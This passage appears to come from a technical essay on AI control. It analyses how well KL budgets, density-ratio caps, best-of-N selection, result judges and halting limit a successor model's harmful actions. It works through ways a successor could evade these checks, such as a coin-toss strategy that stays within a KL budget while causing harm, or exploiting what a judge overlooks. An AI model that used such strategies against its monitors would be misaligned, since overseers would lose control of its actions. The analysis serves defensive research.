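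$$b \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{1}{p} \;-\; \ln 2.$$

The second inequality drops a term that can't be negative, and uses the fact that $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is never more than $\ln 2$. Rearranging gives

$$q \;\le\; \frac{b + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

With $b = 10$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, this is 10.69 divided by 20.72, or about 0.52. This bound is nearly achievable. A successor that tossed a coin before each run, then either behaved exactly like the predecessor or caused the event, would have a KL divergence of 9.7 nats. KL divergence is an average over runs, so the runs that match the predecessor partly offset the runs that cause the event.

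A density-ratio cap doesn't allow this kind of averaging. With a cap of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, the event's probability can't exceed about 0.000022. The table also covers the other methods and a useful task that the predecessor solves once in 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Most it allows for the harm | Most it allows for the useful task |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total surprisal | close to 1 in long runs | close to 1 |
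| KL budget of 10 nats | 0.52 | 1 |
| Halting when the log ratio would pass 10 nats | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Best of 100 plans from the predecessor | 0.0000001 | 0.095 |
| Judge of results who misses 1% of harms | 0.01 | close to 1 |

The row for halting assumes the successor uses its whole allowance on the task and none on wording. The last row assumes the successor attempts the harm every time and the judge is equally likely to miss each attempt.

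A method's KL divergence can therefore be a misleading measure of its safety. Picking the best of 100 plans has a divergence of at most 3.6 nats and keeps the probability of harm to one in ten million. A 3.6-nat limit on divergence alone would let that probability reach 0.21.

A KL budget can limit the average divergence over all runs or, as in He and colleagues' system, the sum of the divergences within each run. The per-run limit can be stricter when a harmful event takes several steps. Suppose the event requires nine consecutive steps, each with a probability of 0.1 under the predecessor. If every run has to stay within 10 nats, the successor does best to raise each step's probability to about 0.73, and all nine steps happen in about 6% of runs, compared with 52% when the same budget applies to the average. But if the event depends on a single step, the coin toss still works.

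By the same formula, even a fairly large budget can prevent copying. The smallest budget that He and colleagues tried was 20 nats for 200 tokens. If the trusted model's average surprisal on a memorised 200-token passage is 3 nats per token, the passage totals 600 nats, and that budget limits the chance of reproducing it exactly to about 3.4%. Five office steps with a probability of 0.1 each total 11.5 nats, so the same budget would let a successor take all five every time. KL budgets are therefore much better at blocking long, specific texts than short plans made of common steps.

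### Why a cap on harm also caps success

A density-ratio cap applies to every result. If $S$ is the set of runs that solve a task and $H$ the set of runs that do harm, then

$$P_{\text{successor}}(S) \le N \cdot P_{\text{predecessor}}(S) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{successor}}(H) \le N \cdot P_{\text{predecessor}}(H).$$

The two limits are the same because the cap doesn't distinguish success from harm. If the predecessor solves a task once in 1,000 runs, then with $N = 100$ the successor can solve it at most one time in ten, however capable it is. Letting the successor solve it every time requires $N = 1{,}000$, which also allows a harm that the predecessor causes once in a million runs to happen as often as once in 1,000.

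A developer can choose $N$ by dividing the tolerable rate of harm by the predecessor's rate. If the predecessor causes the harm once in a million runs and one in 10,000 is tolerable, $N$ can be 100, and the successor can become fully reliable only at tasks that the predecessor already solves at least 1% of the time. If the only evidence is a million harmless runs, the predecessor's rate could still be three in a million, so $N$ has to fall to 33 and the 1% threshold rises to 3%.

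This leaves plenty of room for improvement at everyday work, which the predecessor often gets right. The cap is most restrictive on problems the predecessor almost never solves, where a better model would be most valuable. Trying again doesn't help, because although ten attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance of success, they also give the successor ten chances to do harm. Better instructions or tools might raise the predecessor's success rate without changing $N$, but the developer's evidence that the predecessor is harmless comes from the old instructions and tools.

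The best solution is to combine the cap with a judge of results. Suppose a judge with fixed rules catches 99% of the predecessor's harmful runs. If the predecessor does harm once in a million runs, it does harm that the judge misses once in 100 million. The cap prevents the successor from making these missed harms more than $N$ times as frequent, so with $N = 1{,}000$ they happen at most once in 100,000 runs, even if the successor has learned exactly what the judge overlooks. The successor may still solve the difficult task every time.

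The 99% is hard to measure. If the predecessor does harm once in a million runs, there are hardly any harmful runs to test the judge on. A developer could stage some, but the judge may be worse at catching real harms than staged ones.

### Judging before the plan is finished

Most of these filters need information that isn't available when the agent takes the first step. A filter that judges results has to wait for them, and in the accounts office the first payment has gone out by then. The system could hold back irreversible actions and let the agent work on a copy of the office's records until someone approves the whole week's changes. That works for accounts and software, but not for a phone call or a negotiation, where the next step depends on how somebody responds.

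A complete plan written on Monday can't take account of an invoice that arrives on Wednesday unless it includes instructions for every case that matters. If the system instead chooses again from 100 new plans whenever something unexpected happens, the caps multiply. After five such choices, a result may be up to $10^{10}$ times as probable as it was under the predecessor. Keeping the total at 100 would limit each choice to a factor of about 2.5, so the system could choose from only two plans each time.

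The running ratio handles new observations better. When an invoice arrives, both models read it and the probability of its arriving cancels out of the ratio, so the cap stays valid without any new planning. Under a limit on surprisal, a server failure raises even the predecessor's total, because the predecessor responds with actions it rarely takes, although nothing is wrong with its behaviour.

Halting can do damage. If the system stops the assistant on Wednesday, the mail rule may already exist, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. One remedy is to let the predecessor finish the job, since its own steps leave the ratio unchanged. But the predecessor would have to continue from a situation it might never have reached by itself, where its record is least informative about how it will behave.

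When harm is rare, these filters can also raise many false alarms for each real one. Suppose an office runs 10,000 tasks a day, one task in a million is harmful, and the filter catches every harmful run but also stops 0.13% of harmless ones. It will stop 13 harmless runs a day and one harmful run about every 100 days, which is about 1,300 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer who has dismissed that many alarms may well dismiss the real one too. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company added monitoring of whole action sequences for a long-running model and has kept tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Raising the filter's threshold would reduce interruptions, but it would also let a plan go further before anyone looked at it.
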